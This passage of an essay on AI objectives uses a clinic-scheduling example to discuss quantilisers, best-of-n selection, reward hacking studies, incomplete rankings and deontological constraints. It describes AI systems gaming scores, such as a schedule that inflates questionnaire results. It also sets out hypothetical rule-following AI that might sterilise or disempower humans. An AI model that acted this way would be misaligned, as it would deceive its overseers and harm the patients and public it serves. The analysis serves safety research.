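Comparisons between people are harder to settle by asking. Suppose Priya has migraines, Tom has a bad knee, and one appointment is left. The assistant can ask each of them to rate how much it would help, but neither can tell it how Priya's points compare with Tom's. The off-switch game avoids this problem by having only one human player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this player could represent all of humanity, but then somebody must already have combined everyone's interests into one scale.

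In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell largely follows Harsanyi. He thinks a machine that acts for many people should add up their preferences with equal weight, and he treats comparisons between people as difficult but meaningful. This gives the assistant a rule for Priya and Tom but no common unit for comparing their preferences. If it acts on an average of the possible weights, the result can depend on whose unit it uses, as it did for Juan and Sue.

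*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a working assistant of this kind that helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. It predicts the person's goal and plans its moves with a method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. It was much more effective than an assistant trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, and in a human study it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to take.

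This is good evidence that a system can act usefully while unsure of its objective. But patients can't recognise the best schedule the way a player who wants a particular house can recognise it when it is finished, and each patient has her own idea of which schedule is best.

### Picking at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard a system searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantiliser. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the schedules receptionists might draw up, each weighted by how likely receptionists are to choose it. It sorts these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q (the top tenth if q is 0.1).

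Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let γ(a) be the probability that the receptionists choose schedule a, and c(a) the harm that the score fails to count. Assume that c(a) is never negative. Then:

1. The quantiliser chooses any schedule outside the top fraction with probability 0, and any schedule inside it with probability γ(a)/q.
2. So no schedule is more than 1/q times as likely as it was with the receptionists.
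3. Expected harm is the sum of each schedule's probability times its harm. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, the sum can't either.

With q at 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the receptionists are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 schedules, and one of these would do 50 points of hidden harm. Their expected harm is 50/1,000 = 0.05 points. In the worst case, the bad schedule has the highest score, and the expected harm rises to 0.5 points. The table also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

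| Fraction q | Schedules to pick from | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Expected hidden harm, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.2 | 50 |

The last row shows a maximiser. Picking from the top tenth gives more than half of the maximiser's improvement in score, with a hundredth of its expected harm.

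A cleverer rule could not do better with the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that any strategy making some action more than 1/q times as likely as before would do worse if all the hidden harm lay in that action. Subtracting points for unusual schedules and then maximising does not avoid this problem, because the assistant still settles on one schedule.

### What the limit assumes

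The guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. If the receptionists routinely overlook patients who speak little English, and this loses 5 points a week, the limit on the loss for q = 0.1 is 50 points a week.

The score may also leave out benefits. Suppose a receptionist occasionally squeezes in a worried caller who turns out to have meningitis. If schedules with room for such callers score slightly below the top tenth, the quantiliser will never choose them. The proof does not cover this loss, because it assumes that the uncounted effects are all harmful. If uncounted effects can be enormous in either direction, *when to use quantilization* concludes that only imitating ordinary behaviour exactly, with q = 1, has any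 guarantee.

MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition can weaken the limit. Suppose that at the clinic there is a 10 per cent chance each day that the receptionists leave out home visits, and that serious harm follows only if they do so five days running. If the days are independent, the chance of this in any week is one in 100,000. But if leaving out home visits raises the score, schedules without them make up the whole of the top tenth, so an assistant that quantilises each day separately chooses one every day and the harm is certain. An assistant that quantilised whole weeks would still have at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing that sequence.

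*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making very capable AI safe, rejects quantilisers on the expectation that they would perform much worse at everything they do. For the clinic, this seems too pessimistic. A schedule from the receptionists' top tenth would be an improvement if the score were any good. But for a task that people almost never do well, such as designing a new drug, nearly all the good options would be rarer than one in a million. With q at one in a million, the limit on harm is a million times the ordinary level.

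The plan describes limiting how far ahead a system looks as more promising. It cites an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on overseers' approval of each step, with no reward for later results. This can prevent a model from learning tricks that take several steps to increase its reward. The clinic's assistant would be rewarded when the manager approved a day's schedule, but not when questionnaire scores rose a month later. It would gain nothing from dropping patients who lower the average unless the manager approved.

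Best-of-n sampling, a relative of the quantiliser that Gao and colleagues used in recent experiments on reward models, has a similar limit on expected harm. The chosen answer can't do more harm than all n answers combined, so its expected harm is at most n times the ordinary level. With ten answers, the limit is the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.1, but the average score is slightly lower, at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

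A softer version still favours high scores but sometimes picks a lower one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 per cent. Choosing among 75 candidate actions improved the results by 8 or 9 points in the better settings, but most of the gain disappeared when selection was very soft. No setting was best on both measures under every kind of scoring error, and the researchers call the method a modest mitigation.

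*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that makes it easier to adjust how strongly a system maximises a score. The method draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the engineer has only one setting to choose. For a given average score, it departs from the original model's behaviour almost as little as is theoretically possible. The engineer still has to find the point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer.

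*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another method, which lowers the score of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones. It targets the failure that Gao and colleagues suspected, in which a reward model overrates unfamiliar answers. At the clinic, it would mark down a schedule with no home visits if the clinic had never used such a schedule. The researchers tried the method on mathematics and reasoning problems, whose answers anyone can check.

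None of these experiments put a quantiliser in charge of decisions about people. *When to use quantilization* calls it an open question whether a quantiliser would suit realistic and important tasks.

### Leaving some schedules unranked

Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He started from proofs in population ethics that a system that ranks every pair of populations must violate at least one of several conditions most people find compelling. He suggested that systems should instead leave some pairs unranked, or represent uncertainty about which ranking is right.

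The theorems concern how many people should exist, which a clinic rarely decides unless it offers fertility treatment. But Sen's reason for an incomplete ranking still applies to the clinic. For example, a point for patients with chronic pain might be worth anywhere from half as much to twice as much as a point for patients with depression.

| Schedule | Gain for patients in pain | Gain for patients with depression | Total at equal weights |
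|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| D | 33 | 2 | 35 |

A is better than C for both groups. It is also better than D, because D's extra 3 points for patients in pain can't make up for losing 8 points for patients with depression, even if pain counts double. Whether A is better than B depends on the weights. A maximiser with equal weights would choose A, whereas an assistant with an incomplete ranking would send both options to the manager to decide.

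The benefit depends on a manager having time to decide. If the assistant makes thousands of choices a day, the clinic will need a rule for unranked pairs, such as taking the cheaper schedule. It could then be applying that rule to most of the difficult cases.

An incomplete ranking also does not correct flaws that affect every weighting. Suppose schedule E is the same as A, except that it sends questionnaires an hour after each visit instead of a month later. This adds 5 points to both groups' reported gains without helping anyone. E scores higher than A under every weighting, so the assistant discards A and keeps E.

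### Rules the assistant may not break

The clinic could forbid the dangers it already knows about, for example by telling the assistant never to cancel home visits to raise the score and never to leave someone with suspected cancer waiting more than two weeks. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, recommends considering constraints because she thinks reinforcement learning shares the logic of act utilitarianism, and so its well-known faults. In her view, attempts to separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure tend to collapse, and both a utilitarian and a learning system end up calculating what to do from an immediate signal of what is good.

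A learning system resembles a utilitarian only to a limited extent, because it maximises the reward it receives, whereas a utilitarian counts everyone's well-being. Roff blurs this difference with the example of a man who jumps a queue because his time is worth more to him. The man is behaving selfishly, since a utilitarian would have to count the delay to everyone behind him. The example of the clinic's assistant also does not show that the distinction between criterion and procedure fails. The manager can judge the clinic by its patients' well-being and, for that reason, stop the assistant from maximising the score.

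Fixed rules are hard to apply when actions carry risk. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system that must avoid any such chance can't do anything. At the clinic, somebody might die while waiting under any schedule. The manager could allow schedules with a risk below 1 per cent, but the figure is arbitrary. If the only schedules available in a bad flu season carry risks of 2 and 20 per cent, the rule forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Small permitted risks also add up. After 100 schedules with a risk of 0.9 per cent each, the chance of at least one death is about 60 per cent.

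D'Alessandro argues that whole moral theories built on rules have their own dangers. Deontology judges acts at least partly by duties and prohibitions, and many moderate versions hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for doing equal good. Suppose vaccinating 10,000 people prevents eight hospital admissions and causes one. An assistant that gives harm ten times the weight of benefit will refuse to book the vaccinations, because it counts the harm as 10 and the benefit as 8.

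A powerful system that weighted harms this way might conclude that having children is wrong, because any new person will suffer some harm in her life and her pleasures may not make up for it. Some deontologists think an agent should act now to prevent its own worse wrongs later. A system that accepted this, and expected people to use it to help create many more people, might first try to sterilise or disempower humans, or persuade them to die out voluntarily. D'Alessandro also considers theories that do not add up harms to different people. One version would decide between human extinction and the death of half the population by a weighted coin toss, with odds of only two to one against extinction.

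These scenarios require a system that is extremely capable, follows its theory exactly and lacks the doubts that stop most people from acting on a repugnant conclusion. They are arguments against giving such a system a complete moral theory, and have little bearing on the two-week limit for suspected cancer. D'Alessandro thinks some rules may be useful for narrower systems. Reducing the weight on harm would also help. If the assistant counted harm double, it would book the vaccinations, 8 against 2. But he observes that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory looks like the consequentialism it was meant to replace.

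### Whether anyone should maximise

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, extended the worry about maximising from machines to people. In a 2022 essay on effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, he argued that maximising any one thing endangers everything else, and that nobody really knows what "the good" is. He thought the movement mostly avoided the danger because its members were moderate and cared about several things, but that its central idea offered little protection.

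A defender of maximising can reply that moral uncertainty is a reason for moderation. Suppose the clinic's director is 60 per cent confident that life satisfaction is what matters and 40 per cent confident that relief from pain is. She has 100 appointments to divide, and the value achieved for each aim is ten times the square root of the number of appointments it receives. Giving all 100 to life satisfaction has an expected value of 60. An even split has an expected value of 70.7, and the best division, about 69 to 31, has 72.1. She therefore maximises expected value by serving both aims, and an even split is only slightly worse than the best division.

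The reply works because each extra appointment adds less than the one before. If every appointment added the same amount, the director would maximise expected value by giving all of them to the aim she thinks more likely to be right. Karnofsky's warning therefore matters most where returns do not diminish, as when someone counts the well-being of ever larger future populations.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary published in September, discusses that kind of case. It criticises total utilitarianism, the standard form of the view, and says that many influential people at AI companies lean towards it. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, far happier than people and much more numerous, the theory could imply that we should give them nearly all resources, or let them replace humanity. The concern is that these people would accept a risk of human extinction for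 the sake of a much larger total of well-being, though the commentary doesn't claim that they want extinction.

There is little evidence about the companies. AI Frontiers relies mainly on people's connections with effective altruism and on one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The people it names include Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic but has argued against maximising. The philosophical objection doesn't depend on this evidence.

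Defenders of welfare-based ethics can reply that the danger comes from maximising a guess, which valuing well-being does not require. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI systems are conscious, and that if they are, replacing humanity would produce a thousand times as much well-being as keeping it. A system that maximises expected well-being would multiply the two, calculate that replacement produces ten times as much well-being, and choose it. An assistant that left uncertain comparisons unranked would not choose replacement, because the weight given to the machines' happiness could be as low as zero. D'Alessandro adds a reason for caution that is compatible with any theory, which is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but never extinction.

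The reply answers only part of the objection, because total utilitarianism could still favour replacing us even if everyone knew that the machines were conscious and happier than we are. Someone who values well-being can reject that conclusion by caring more about people who already exist than about creating happy new beings, but that changes her theory of what is right. Better measurement or a more cautious machine would not settle the disagreement between the two theories.

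*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* is an online discussion that attributes the commentary to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. One reader there complains that the commentary treats impartiality as wrong because it can lead to an unwelcome conclusion. Impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves, which they did not welcome either. Another reader doubts Eigenism, the alternative the commentary recommends, which weights other people's well-being by how closely connected one is to them. An assistant that applied Eigenism on the clinic manager's behalf might book her cousins before other patients.

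A third reader argues that even people who would welcome happy machines as successors have reason to make AI safe first, since a system with the wrong aims would not produce well-being for anyone. Adelstein, a philosopher interviewed by the research organisation Forethought, thinks handing high-stakes decisions to AI systems is the most likely route to a great future. The interview also covers whether people should be able to take back control. If they can't, they will be unable to correct a system that has learned the wrong idea of well-being.
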